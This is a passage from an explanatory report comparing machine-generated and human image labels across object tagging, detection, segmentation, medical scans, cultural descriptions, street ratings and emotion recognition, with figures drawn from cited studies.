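- **Variance, 8.0 points.** This is the accuracy that individuals lost compared with the majority vote on each picture.
- **Bias, 4.5 points.** The majority vote lost this much compared with the best estimate.

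If the estimate is worse than the best possible answer, the true bias is larger than measured and the true noise is smaller. Still, more of the measured avoidable error came from disagreement among readers, which a vote removes, than from a stereotype they shared.

Voting does much less to correct the models' errors on altered pictures. Each of the five main models in the 2025 test gave the expected answer between 74% and 77% of the time, so a vote among them would usually give that answer too. The comparison is only rough, because guessing how a street voted is much harder than counting legs. But it is consistent with the errors that machines share on silhouettes and other distorted images.

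People and models also differ in what they leave out. In a 2016 interview on the podcast Data Skeptic, a researcher described human "reporting bias", the tendency of people to mention only a few of the things they can see in a picture. An extra machine label may therefore name a real object that the annotator didn't bother to mention, such as a traffic light in a street scene, or an object that isn't there, such as a bus. Someone should check which it is before treating the label as a hallucination.

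### Finding the fault in a finished dataset

Labels made this way will undercount odd cases. Suppose 100 dogs in a set of 10,000 photographs have three legs. If a model records four legs for 65 of them, about the error rate for missing parts in *CounterCount*, the labels will show at most 35 three-legged dogs. If the model makes no other mistakes, its accuracy will still be 99.35%. The error rate for real photographs may be different, because the *CounterCount* pictures were computer-generated.

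A random sample of 100 photographs would include only about one of these dogs, so the project has to look for odd cases, for example by collecting photographs from a charity that rehomes injured dogs. It can also make edited pairs from some of its own images, as Alzahrani and colleagues did, and check whether the label changes when the picture changes.

The other sign is that two labels occur together more often than the objects do. Suppose people label 500 random street photographs without seeing the model's answers, and half of the photographs contain a traffic light. People find a bus in 50 of the 250 pictures with a traffic light and in 25 of the 250 without one. The model labels a bus in 90 of the first group and 25 of the second. The counts match in the pictures without a traffic light, so the extra 40 probably come from the model associating buses with traffic lights. A second person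 should check the disputed pictures, because some may contain a small bus that the first person missed.

To check individual labels, the project can ask the model to draw a box around each object. The model then has to give a location for any bus it invented, and a reviewer can quickly see what is inside the box. The project can also cover that area and ask again. If the model still reports a bus, it probably inferred the bus from the rest of the street.

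Human labels need a different check. If the target is rare, the project can mix in extra images known to contain it and count how many each annotator misses. The extra images also make the target less rare, which should keep annotators looking for longer, although they may raise more false alarms.

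## Labelling objects, outlines and specialist images

Labels for objects and their outlines should be among the easiest to hand over to a machine, because whether a street scene contains a truck, and where the truck's edges are, are matters of fact. For common objects in everyday photographs, models now produce labels that are almost as useful for training as human ones. They do much worse when a category is rare or has a vague name, or when the images come from an unusual source such as a dashboard camera or a CT scanner.

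### Tagging objects

Xie and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-VL tag images from two datasets that people had already labelled. COCO has 80 common categories, and its 82,081 training images average 2.9 tags each. Objects365 has many less familiar categories, and the 104,395 images they took from it cover 251 categories and average 6.3 tags each. They compared asking one question that listed every category with asking a separate yes-or-no question about each, then combined the two in a two-stage method of their own. The table gives results for the smaller of two Qwen3-VL models, with precision and recall averaged over the categories. Computing time is relative to the list question on COCO.

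| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | One list question | 67.6% | 93.8% | 0.79 | 1 |
| COCO | Yes-or-no questions | 77.1% | 90.3% | 0.83 | 14 |
| COCO | Two-stage method | 85.3% | 87.3% | 0.86 | 1.3 |
| Objects365 | One list question | 33.0% | 79.4% | 0.47 | 2.5 |
| Objects365 | Yes-or-no questions | 37.0% | 75.7% | 0.50 | 54 |
| Objects365 | Two-stage method | 53.5% | 65.6% | 0.59 | 5.5 |

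As with the street photograph, the list question found more of the objects but raised more false alarms, because the items already on a list influence the next ones. Asking about each object separately is slow, though, since each Objects365 image takes 251 questions instead of one. The wording also mattered. "Carefully examine the image and decide if it contains a truck" gave much better tags than "Is there a truck in this image?"

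The F1 scores for the yes-or-no questions, 0.50 and 0.83, correspond to the estimate that raw machine tags reach 50% to 80% of human quality. The model was scored against the datasets' own human tags, so the original annotators would score 100% by definition, and the model lost points whenever it found something they had missed. A single crowd worker would not have scored 100% either, because COCO pooled the answers of eight workers per image, and Objects365 had inspectors and examiners check the work of trained annotators.

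#### The two-stage method

The two-stage method starts with shorter list questions. Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT to group categories that often appear together, then asked Qwen3-VL which objects from each group were in the image, one group at a time. In the second stage, the model answered a yes-or-no question about each object it had named. The first stage leaves only about four of COCO's 80 categories to check per image, so the whole process takes little more time than a single list question.

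Grouping things that appear together worked better than grouping them at random or keeping them apart, with much higher precision and only slightly lower recall. Xie and colleagues say this may be because similar candidates compete within a group, so the model names only those it is most confident about. That is hard to reconcile with their explanation of false tags, in which naming one object makes the model more likely to name others that usually appear with it.

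The second stage also clarifies the category names. Some have several meanings, such as "apple", which is also a technology brand. Others are too broad, such as "tie", which can mean anything knotted. Others are incomplete. In Objects365, "mask" means a face mask and "marker" means a marker pen, but a model that takes "mask" literally will also tag carnival masks. "Tape" could likewise mean sticky tape or a measuring tape. GPT-4o therefore supplies a fuller description of each category, the broader type it belongs to, and up to five similar-looking categories that the category excludes.

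Clearer names helped only slightly. On Objects365, the list question alone had an F1 of 0.47. Adding the yes-or-no questions as a second stage raised this to 0.55, grouping raised it to 0.58, and the clearer names raised it to 0.59. About 37% of the final tags still didn't match a human tag. Some of these were probably real objects that the annotators had missed, but the study doesn't report how many.

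#### Training on machine tags

To measure downstream performance, Xie and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on each set of tags and calculated each classifier's mean average precision. For each category, the classifier ranks the test images by its confidence that they contain the object. Average precision is high if the images that do contain it rank near the top, and mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all categories.

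On COCO, the classifier scored 83.3% when trained on human tags and 82.8% when trained on tags from the two-stage method with the larger Qwen3-VL model. On Objects365, it scored 1.4 points lower with the machine tags than with human tags. Tags from yes-or-no questions alone had left gaps of 2.5 points on COCO and 3.7 on Objects365. Machine tagging can cost as little as a thousandth of what human tagging does, so many projects would accept even the larger gaps.

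Tags this inaccurate can train such a good classifier partly because average precision depends only on the order in which the classifier ranks the images. A classifier that detects markers too often can still score just as well, provided the images with real markers rank highest. A project that needs a definite yes or no for each image would also have to choose a cut-off, and would need some reliable human labels to do so.

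For some Objects365 categories, the classifier did better when trained on machine tags than on human ones. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the annotators, who they say made many mistakes on objects that are hard to recognise and may have been tired or inattentive. The test labels came from the same human process, which if anything should have favoured the classifier trained on human tags. But the paper highlights the ten categories out of 251 with the largest differences, and a few of those differences could be luck.

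The researchers also dropped every Objects365 category with fewer than 100 examples, because classifiers do badly on these however good the labels are. This makes the comparison clearer, but the results don't cover the rarest objects. The results also come entirely from everyday photographs.

### Drawing boxes

For detection, the labeller has to find every instance of an object and mark where it is. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) tested three open detectors that accept category names as text. The researchers work at the University of Michigan and Voxel51, a company that makes tools for image data. They had the detectors draw boxes on four datasets that people had already labelled. They then trained small, fast detectors from scratch on either the machine boxes or the human ones, in 445 training runs.

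The table shows results for the smallest of these detectors, with a well-chosen confidence setting for the machine boxes. Scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 1, and a box counts as correct if its overlap with a human box is more than half.

| Dataset | Categories | F1 of machine boxes | Detector trained on human boxes | Detector trained on machine boxes | Machine as share of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
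| PASCAL VOC (web photographs) | 20 | 0.79 | 0.756 | 0.718 | 95% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 80 | 0.64 | 0.496 | 0.460 | 93% |
| LVIS (everyday scenes, many rare objects) | 1,203 | 0.22 | 0.087 | 0.064 | 74% |
| BDD (views from cars) | 10 | 0.50 | 0.434 | 0.298 | 69% |

The driving images have the fewest categories but the largest relative gap. Griffin and colleagues think this is because views from a car are unlike the images the labelling models were trained on. So people can't judge how hard a labelling job will be for a machine just by counting the categories.

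Labelling by machine costs far less than labelling by hand. The four training sets contain about 3.4 million objects. At 3.6 cents a box, one of the lowest commercial rates, paying people to label them would cost about $124,000. The fastest model took 1.27 hours and used $1.18 of rented computing. This comparison leaves out the human labels needed to check the result. The human times and costs are estimates, but even a large error in them would barely change the comparison.

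#### Missing boxes and wrong boxes

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the user decides how high it must be for the box to count. Griffin and colleagues found that a high threshold, which a cautious user would probably choose, produced boxes that trained a worse detector. On PASCAL VOC, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the precision of one model's boxes from 59% to 94%, but recall fell from 89% to 56%, and the performance of the detector trained on them fell from 0.715 to 0.612. The threshold of 0.8 gave the worst detector for every combination of dataset and labelling model they compared in detail.

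This is probably because training treats everything outside the boxes as background. A missing box therefore trains the detector to ignore a real object, which does more harm than an occasional wrong box. Someone who only checked whether a sample of boxes was correct would prefer the high threshold and never notice the missing boxes. The reviewer should also look at whole images and count the objects without boxes.

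Some categories had no boxes. In the driving images, two of the three models never labelled a "rider", meaning a person on a bicycle or motorcycle, at any threshold. Detectors trained on their boxes scored zero for riders, compared with 0.313 for a detector trained on human boxes. Griffin and colleagues suggest that a more descriptive category name might fix this. A project should check that every category has roughly as many labels as expected.

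As in the tagging study, training on machine labels sometimes produced the better model. Detectors trained on machine boxes beat the one trained on human boxes at finding buses, bears and toasters. The toaster result looks more like noise from a rare category than a real advantage, because the score fell from 0.48 to 0.19 and then recovered to 0.46 as the threshold increased.

#### How many human labels the machine labels are worth

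A detector that reaches 95% of human performance usually needs many more labels to close the gap, because each additional label improves it less than the one before. *Single-Pass Object-Focused Data Selection* (2024) therefore compares machine labels for a whole dataset with human labels for part of it. On PASCAL VOC, machine boxes for all the images were about as useful as human boxes for a random 30%, and machine masks were about as useful as human masks for 20%. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and LoveDA, a set of aerial images, machine labels for all the images were less useful than human labels for 5%.

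A project with aerial photographs could therefore have got a better model by paying people to label one image in 20. Training on machine labels first and then on a small human-labelled set also beat machine labels alone at every budget tested. Both studies predate SAM 3, which is considerably better at finding objects from a text description, so machine labels would probably score higher now. But Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 still performs poorly on thermal images, aircraft types and medical terms unless it is first trained on some human-labelled examples.

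### Drawing outlines

Tracing an object's outline by hand takes about ten times as long as drawing a box around it, so automation can save the most time on outlines. The largest projects use a "data engine", in which a model drafts outlines, people correct them, and the model trains on the corrections so that its next drafts need less correction.

*Segment Anything* (2023), which introduced SAM 3's predecessor SAM, did this in three stages. In the first, professional annotators clicked on an object and SAM drew a mask around it, which they could refine with more clicks or a brush and eraser. The researchers retrained SAM six times during this stage, and the time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. In the second stage, SAM masked the objects it detected with high confidence and people outlined the rest. The time per mask rose back to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder to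 outline.

In the third stage, people did no outlining. The software placed a grid of 32 by 32 points on each image, and at each point SAM could propose masks for a whole object, a part of it and a smaller part. The software kept a mask if SAM gave it a high confidence score and if it stayed nearly the same when the cut-off for including a pixel moved slightly, then removed duplicates. This produced 1.1 billion masks for 11 million images. People had helped to make about 10 million masks in the first two stages, less than 1% of the total, and the published dataset excludes them.

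To check the quality, professional annotators corrected all the masks in 500 random images, about 50,000 in total. For 94% of the masks, the original and corrected versions overlapped by more than 90%. Earlier studies had put the overlap between two people's outlines at 85% to 91%. The comparison favours the machine because the annotators edited its masks with its own tools and may have accepted edges they would have drawn differently, while two people working from a blank image have no shared starting point. There is stronger evidence from a model trained only on the automatic masks, which did nearly as well as one trained on all the masks.

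#### Adding names

SAM's masks have no names, which is one reason that people could leave the process so early. An edge is usually visible in the picture, whereas a name depends on what somebody means by it. SAM 3's masks do have names, and its data engine needs more checking:

1. A model proposes short phrases for things in the image, such as "striped cat", as well as phrases for similar things that aren't there.
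2. SAM 3 draws a mask for everything it thinks matches each phrase.
3. A checker accepts or rejects each mask.
4. A second check establishes whether anything that matches the phrase still has no mask.
5. People add, remove or redraw masks wherever the second check fails.

At first people did both checks, but later two models did most of them. Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same images of food and drink, a subject on which neither SAM 3 nor the checking models had been trained. The table shows the seconds of human work per image-phrase pair.

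| Method | Object present | Object absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person outlines everything | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| A person starts from SAM 3's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People do both checks, then fix failures | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| Models do both checks, people fix failures | 152 | 6 | 23 |

A draft alone saved annotators only 4% of their time. Splitting the work into separate checks saved far more, and automating the checks halved the time again. Most of the saving came from phrases for things that weren't in the picture, which made up 88.5% of the pairs. When the object was present, the full system cut the time by only about a third. For a project that mostly outlines objects known to be present, the saving should be closer to a third than to three quarters.

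The checking models were about as accurate as people. When judging individual masks, they agreed with the majority of human checkers 77.7% of the time, compared with 75% for a single person. When judging whether anything was missing, they scored 81.1%, compared with 81.8% for a person. People's scores are low, which suggests that many of these cases are borderline. In a new subject area, the models can usually check masks without extra training, but they need a few thousand human examples to match people at checking whether anything is missing.

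Without people to fix the failures, the masks are still clearly worse than human ones. SAM 3 alone scored 54.0 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding the right objects with outlining them well. Adding the checking models raised the score to 62.3, and a person scored 72.8. Carion and colleagues still used machine-only labels for their largest dataset, which has 1.4 billion masks, alongside 52 million masks that passed higher-quality checks by people or machines.

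Video labelling was slower when annotators started from SAM 3's masks. Checking and correcting the masks for an object throughout a clip took them about 54 minutes per phrase, compared with 38 minutes when they started from nothing. However, they found 9% more objects with the masks, which drew their attention to things they would have missed. People verified every video in the final dataset.

### Medical scans

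An outline on a medical scan can affect treatment directly. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that errors of about a millimetre in outlining the target for prostate radiotherapy raised the risk of the cancer returning by 8% to 24%. The people qualified to draw these outlines are scarce and expensive. A CT scan is a stack of images, and *AbdomenAtlas-8K* estimates that an expert needs 30 to 60 minutes to outline one organ in one scan.

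At that rate, outlining the eight structures in its 8,448 scans would take at least 33,000 hours. The project finished in three weeks by using active learning, which directs human effort to the examples that should improve the model most. A larger version, *AbdomenAtlas* (2024), has 20,460 scans from 112 hospitals. Its ten radiologists outlined 22 structures by hand in the first 5,246 scans, then revised a model's drafts for the rest while the model learned from their revisions.

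In *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025), four senior radiologists revised the drafts until they needed no more major changes. Six junior radiologists then checked the outlines and sent any with serious problems back to the seniors. The dataset also includes 51,800 tumour masks that radiologists checked by eye, without biopsies to confirm them. A radiologist can see whether a mask fits the edge of a liver, but a biopsy may be needed to establish that a dark patch is a tumour. The tumour masks are therefore best treated as radiologists' opinions, and a model trained on them will learn any mistakes the radiologists share.

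#### How good the drafts are

*Opportunistic Promptable Segmentation* (Church, 2026) describes a model that draws complete outlines of lesions from the arrows, lines and measurements radiologists left on scans during routine work. In 60 cancer cases, radiologists judged that 62% of the outlines needed no changes, 25% minor changes and 13% major ones. Outlines based on arrows needed the most correction, presumably because an arrow shows where a lesion is but not how large it is.

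The time saved varies widely between studies. In *Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?* (2023), three doctors with ten years' experience worked about 25% faster when they corrected SAM's drafts. Neurohive's *MedSAM2*, an article about a medical version of SAM 2, reports that in a project that labelled 5,000 lesions, the time to outline a lesion on a CT scan fell from 526 seconds to 74 over three rounds. MedSAM2 works on whole stacks of images, which take much longer to outline by hand than single images, so a good draft saves more time. The annotators may also have become faster with practice.

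Dong and colleagues examined who benefits from using SAM to outline lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous. They compared a senior radiologist, a fifth-year medical student and three people with no medical background who had 90 minutes of training. Everyone outlined nodules both by hand and with SAM, where they clicked inside the nodule to extend the mask or outside to trim it. The test images came from 1,179 patients.

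With SAM's help, accuracy improved for everybody, by 3.8% for the people without medical training, 1.4% for the radiologist and 1.2% for the student. The student and the untrained group also worked about 30% faster, but the radiologist was slightly slower. Dong and colleagues suggest that the radiologist was already close to the best possible performance and had to switch from drawing to a less familiar way of working. The student using SAM was about as accurate as the radiologist working by hand, and the untrained group using SAM about as accurate as the student working by hand.

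SAM needed human clicks to produce accurate masks. The study measures accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two masks share divided by the sum of their areas. SAM scored 45% with no clicks, 65% with one attempt at clicking, and 85% when people could see each result and click again. A simulation that chose its clicks automatically from the correct mask, which annotators don't have, reached only 75%. Fully automatic models trained on other lung scans scored 10% to 22% below the people using SAM.

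A Dice score of 85% on a small object is better than it looks, because small objects are hard to score well on. If someone outlines a round nodule 10 pixels across and makes it one pixel too small all the way round, the Dice score is only 78%. The same error on an organ 100 pixels across gives 98%. Projects should therefore avoid using the same passing score for nodules and livers.

Ground-glass nodules look like a faint haze and resemble the healthy lung around them, so both the untrained annotators and the automatic models had their highest failure rates on them. The radiologist and the student could outline them accurately without SAM. A hospital that gave the whole job to untrained people with a model would therefore get its worst outlines on these nodules.

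#### Disagreement between clinicians

These accuracy scores depend on whose outline counts as correct. For the nodule study's test images, one radiologist spent nearly three years producing the reference masks, starting from drafts made by older software. The scores measure agreement with that radiologist's judgement, which the drafts may have biased towards the kind of edge that software draws. The scans used to train the automatic models had a stronger reference. At least three radiologists outlined each nodule independently, and the final mask kept only the points that at least two of them marked.

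*WORD* (2021), a dataset of abdominal scans, used no drafts because they might influence annotators, especially where the edge of an organ is faint. A senior oncologist took 1.2 to 2.6 hours per scan to outline 16 organs, and checking and discussing the result took up to another hour. The team also compared this oncologist's outlines with another expert's and with the final agreed version, to show how much clinicians differ on each organ.

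Few projects could do this for thousands of training scans, but a test set may need only a few dozen. Drawing from scratch matters most for the test set, because if clinicians correct the model's draft instead, every edge they leave alone counts as a perfect match for the model.

### Species

In medical work, experts usually do the human labelling, but wildlife photographs often go to ordinary annotators, who may know less about the subject than a model does. For example, on the ImageNet pictures of weasels, polecats and ferrets, GPT-4o agreed with an outside expert much more often than with the original crowd labels. A project that judged GPT-4o against the crowd labels might have kept the less accurate annotators.

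To allow for this weakness, SAM 3's data engine lets annotators research an unfamiliar name and reject the phrase if they still aren't sure the species is in the picture. This makes the labels more consistent but removes some of the hardest species from the dataset. A high score on the remaining images is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do on the rejected ones.

When SAM 3 doesn't recognise a species name, the engine gives it a broader term that it does recognise, and the resulting masks go to the checkers. This works because a fish's outline is the same whether it is labelled by species or as a fish. But somebody has to choose the right broader term, which is easy to get wrong. In their example of the method, Carion and colleagues wrongly pair *Zanclus cornutus*, a reef fish, with the term "frog".

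A wildlife project can split the job in the same way. A model can find and outline the animals, which needs little zoological knowledge, and specialists can spend their time identifying the species. If a model also suggests species, the project should test it against labels the specialists made without seeing its suggestions, especially on rare species that look like common ones.

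## Describing people, homes and places across cultures

An expert can usually identify the species in a photograph. Labels for people, homes and streets are harder to check because they often mix what is in the picture with the annotator's interpretation. Two people may agree that a kitchen contains a bucket and a tap but disagree about whether it looks poor. A model's labels also reflect a point of view, so anyone using a model for this work needs to know whose view its labels resemble.

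### Homes around the world

*Perception of Visual Content* (Pratama, Fan and Demartini, 2025) compared human and machine annotations of 1,886 photographs from Dollar Street, a collection showing how families with different incomes live in 50 countries. The photographs covered eight subjects, such as kitchens, front doors and hand washing. Three Mechanical Turk workers each gave every image five to ten short tags. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on COCO listed the objects it found, and BLIP, a model from 2022, wrote a caption.

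The researchers used a language model to turn each annotation into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 would mean no measurable difference. The average score was 0.69 between captions and human tags, 0.50 between captions and detected objects, and 0.49 between detected objects and human tags.

These scores partly reflect the form of the annotations. The detector could name only the objects on COCO's list, whereas the workers and BLIP could also write "washing" or "dirty". The study doesn't report how similar the three workers' tags were to one another, so there is no human score to compare with the 0.69. The researchers also dropped 244 images that lacked a usable caption or a confident detection from the models, so the comparison leaves out some of the machines' worst failures.

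#### Predicting region and income

Pratama and colleagues then tested how well the annotations predicted where a photograph came from and how much the family earned. The four regions were equally common, so guessing would give an F1 of about 0.25. Income predictions were scored by their error, so lower is better.

| Annotations used | Region (F1) | Income (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tags | 0.35 | 1,843 |
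| Captions | 0.41 | 1,925 |
| Detected objects | 0.37 | 1,979 |
| Objects and captions | 0.38 | 1,817 |
| Objects and human tags | 0.36 | 1,870 |
| Captions and human tags | 0.36 | 2,006 |
| All three | 0.39 | 1,843 |

Pratama and colleagues conclude that machines can't yet replace human annotations, but these overall results don't show that. Human tags were the least useful for predicting region. For predicting income, they were more useful than either set of machine tags alone. The two machine sets together did slightly better than the human tags, though the difference was smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

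The evidence in favour of human tags comes mostly from smaller groups of images. Human tags gave the lowest error in estimating income for living rooms, for places where families eat dinner, and for photographs from Asia. But the researchers compared seven combinations of annotations across eight subjects and four regions, so some combinations would do best by chance. Only about 45 of the test images showed living rooms.

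Predicting region or income is also different from describing a picture well. If a captioning model called every poor family's kitchen "dirty", its captions would help to predict income even though they were wrong about the clean ones. An accurate tag such as "family" might not help at all. To find out whether a model could replace these workers, someone would have to check the annotations against the photographs, preferably with help from people who live in similar homes. Both models are old, so the study is weak evidence about current ones.

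#### Closer agreement on European homes

All three kinds of annotation tended to agree more on photographs from Europe. Pratama and colleagues suggest that both the workers and the models were more familiar with Western homes. They did not test this explanation, and they chose workers by track record rather than by location.

The detector's vocabulary may also be a reason. The researchers note that hand-washing photographs may show buckets more often in Africa and sinks more often in Europe. COCO's categories include sinks but not buckets, so the detector could match the workers' word for a sink but not for a bucket. This would still be a kind of Western bias, since somebody chose the list, but a longer list might fix it without a better model. Closer agreement also doesn't prove that the European labels were more accurate.

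### What speakers of different languages mention

What people mention when they describe a picture depends partly on their language. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, studied captions that speakers of seven languages, including English, Russian and Japanese, wrote for about 3,600 images. They translated the captions into English and listed the objects, attributes and relations in each. Sets of captions from three languages mentioned 46% more objects than sets from one language, and 66% more relations, such as one object being on top of another. On average, two languages had only 63% of their objects in common. Translation probably caused little of this variation, because native speakers judged that it had preserved 98% of the important information.

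Languages also divide objects into categories differently. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) gives the example of "Heuriger benches", which some German speakers recognise and English speakers call tables. An annotator limited to an English list can correctly label them as tables, but the dataset then loses a distinction that matters to some of its users.

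Culture can affect which part of an image people focus on. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, cite research in which Westerners focused more on the central figure and East Asians more on the surroundings. The vision-language models they tested did better on the Western half of each task than on the East Asian half. Asking in a language closer to the culture could reduce the gap, but this worked much better if the model's language component was trained on plenty of text in that language. With such a model, the gap was smaller even when the question was in English. A project can't judge how much of a language was in the training text from a list of supported languages, since a model may answer fluently in a language that made up little of it.

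A project that wants fuller descriptions could ask a model for captions in several languages and merge them. When Ye, Santy and colleagues tried this with two models, the merged captions mentioned 22% more objects than captions in one language, about half the gain they had found with captions written by people. But they didn't check whether each object was in the picture, so some of the extra ones may have been hallucinations.

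These differences cause problems when a project uses labels in one language to organise material in another. Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language*, used automatic English captions to find Hindi words in recordings of people describing pictures. To find the Hindi word for "car", their software looked for a sound that recurred in descriptions of images whose English captions mentioned a car. If a Hindi speaker described one of these images without mentioning the car, the recording did not contain the word, even though the caption was correct.

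### How safe or wealthy a street looks

Planners and researchers use ratings of street photographs to map which areas people find safe, lively or beautiful. These ratings are response labels, so the correct answer depends on who is responding. For *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (Quintana, Gu and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 people in Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the United States compared pairs of images from a set of 400. Significant differences between groups were most common for safety, and were more common between genders than between age, income, education or ethnic groups.

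The study found no differences between demographic groups in Santiago or Singapore, and typical scores from the five countries were fairly close, so a pooled rating may be adequate for some purposes. But people's ratings could depend on whether a street was in their own city. People in Santiago rated other cities' streets about half a standard deviation more beautiful than their own, whereas people around Amsterdam rated their own slightly more beautiful.

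Quintana and colleagues also tested an existing model trained on Place Pulse 2.0, an older set of ratings by people from 162 countries. Its median scores were 15% to 70% higher than the new participants' scores for positive qualities such as beauty, and up to 32% lower for negative ones. A city using this model to find unpleasant streets would probably miss some.

Newer vision-language models do about as well as people on some of these ratings. In *UrbanFeel* (2025), most models matched or beat human accuracy on which streets looked safe, lively or beautiful, but the models averaged 10 percentage points below people on which looked wealthy. Their average accuracy on safety was only 50.6%, so if people scored about the same, they often disagreed with the reference answers too.

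*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compared seven models with 12 Montreal residents on 100 street scenes, half of them computer-generated. The residents labelled 30 aspects of each scene, from vegetation and seating to their overall impression. The best model, a version of Claude Sonnet, averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models generally did better on visible features than on impressions, and better where the residents agreed with one another. The scores are low partly because each image had only one to three human responses, which is a weak reference for judging the models.

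For the overall impression, residents most often chose "accessible" or "comfortable", while several models often answered "not applicable". Abstaining can be reasonable if the picture shows too little. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026), the same researcher argues that tests should report abstentions and disagreements as results. A planner who discarded every "not applicable" would have ratings only for the streets where the model gave a definite answer.

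#### Whose view the models give

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe 3,000 street scenes from around the world. Each model described every scene once with a neutral prompt and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions. The neutral descriptions were closest in meaning to those from the viewpoint of Europe and Northern America, with an average distance of 0.134, compared with 0.174 for the other regions. When the models rated the streets for qualities such as safety and wealth, the European and Northern American viewpoint again changed the ratings least, and the sub-Saharan African viewpoint changed them most.

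This experiment compares each model with its own imitation of people from a region. The models' default view is close to the one they produce when imitating Westerners, but the experiment does not show that Europeans or North Americans would agree with it. The neutral prompt was also in English, which may have pulled the default towards English-speaking countries.

Zhao and colleagues compared models' descriptions of 1,000 photographs with those written by volunteers for Geograph, a project covering Britain and Ireland. Asking for a British viewpoint brought the models' descriptions only slightly closer to the human ones, reducing a distance of about 0.53 by 0.005 to 0.016. The models' descriptions were also more like one another and much more positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.39 for the volunteers' descriptions and ranged from 0.82 to 0.98 for the models'. The study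 exaggerates the difference in variety because it compares many human authors with one model at a time. The volunteers had also visited the places and could mention things that the photographs didn't show.

Zhao and colleagues also used Quintana and colleagues' data to check whether models reproduce differences between genders, age groups and countries. In 81.7% of the cases, a model ranked two streets the same way for every group, which removed the differences found among people. Models reproduced the human pattern in only 2.2% of cases. A map based on these ratings would make public opinion look more certain than it is, and telling the model to answer as a local resident would not fix this. The project needs ratings from residents for at least a sample of streets, and should keep each group's results separate.

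### Emotions

An emotion label can record either the feeling a person in the picture seems to express or the feeling the picture evokes in viewers. A laughing soldier in a photograph might seem joyful but frighten viewers. Annotators told only to label "the emotion in this image" have to choose which feeling to record.

#### What a face seems to express

Experts often disagree about facial expressions. The EmoNet-Face-HQ benchmark has 2,500 computer-generated portraits, and four psychology experts rated each one for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences between ratings more than small ones. Agreement between two experts averaged only 0.20 across all the emotions, and 0.47 on the five they agreed about most, which included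 anger, amusement and surprise.

The benchmark's creators had concluded that vision-language models were on average hardly better than guessing. But one of their prompts required exactly 25 emotions for each face. An expert typically marked about eight, so a model that followed the instructions had to list many emotions that an expert would not. On the five clearest emotions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.00 with this prompt and 0.43 with another that gave examples and set no number.

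Hallmen and colleagues instead asked 11 open models a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion and used the probability of "yes" as the rating. On the same five emotions, the models' average agreement with an expert rose from 0.43 with written lists to 0.55. Every model now agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another. A stricter standard is the average of three experts' ratings, which scored 0.56 against the fourth expert, and only one model was clearly better than that.

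A project that copies this method can't count on the same result. The researchers converted the probabilities to the 0–7 scale by matching them to the spread of the experts' ratings, which requires some human-rated images. Without this step, the average fell to 0.42 and only two models clearly beat the agreement between experts. The faces were also artificial. On real photographs of people posing six expressions, using probabilities instead of written answers raised accuracy by only three percentage points on average and made two models less accurate.

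Average accuracy can also hide a bias towards positive answers. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* tested three Gemini models on emotions expressed through gestures. The best model identified 85% of the positive expressions but only 59% of the negative ones, while people identified 76% and 77%. This model would therefore be much worse than human annotators at finding signs of distress.

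#### What a picture makes viewers feel

*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on three collections of images that psychologists use to evoke emotions. Between 39 and 70 people had rated each image, and the models had to name the emotion with the highest average rating. On the two collections that used the same six emotions, Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall F1 scores, 0.84 and 0.69. Yet it correctly identified none of the 29 images for which anger was the top emotion. These were so few among the nearly 1,200 images that they barely affected the overall score.

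When models also rated the strength of each feeling, their ratings correlated fairly well with the human averages, with mean correlations of 0.71 to 0.82. The correlations were lower, at about 0.5, for arousal, meaning how stirring or calming an image is. The models also tended to overstate how strongly people would react. A researcher could use them to find candidates for a set of sad pictures, but would still need people to check that the pictures were equally upsetting.

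Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to label 88 of the 1,676 images, probably including many of the most intense ones. The newer Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 models refused none. A project that relies on a hosted model should count the refusals, because the unlabelled images are unlikely to be a random sample.

Nowicki and colleagues also tried to predict individual reactions by giving two models each rater's age, gender, country and mood, but this had only small and inconsistent effects. Information about the culture itself may be more useful, since a country's name presumably helps little if the model hasn't learned how people there tend to react. *ArtECulture* (2026) tested whether models could predict how people from different cultures respond to art. Adding relevant cultural knowledge to the prompt made every model more accurate, and training on examples helped much more.

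Current models seem to know less about non-Western cultures than Western ones. *ArtECulture* reports a bias towards Western cultural knowledge that the language of the prompt doesn't fully explain. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which tests models on situations that evoke different emotions in different cultures, also finds that they capture non-Western norms poorly. The models were less accurate on questions with images than on those with text alone, so a model that does well on a written test of cultural knowledge may still misread a symbolic picture.

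### Describing people

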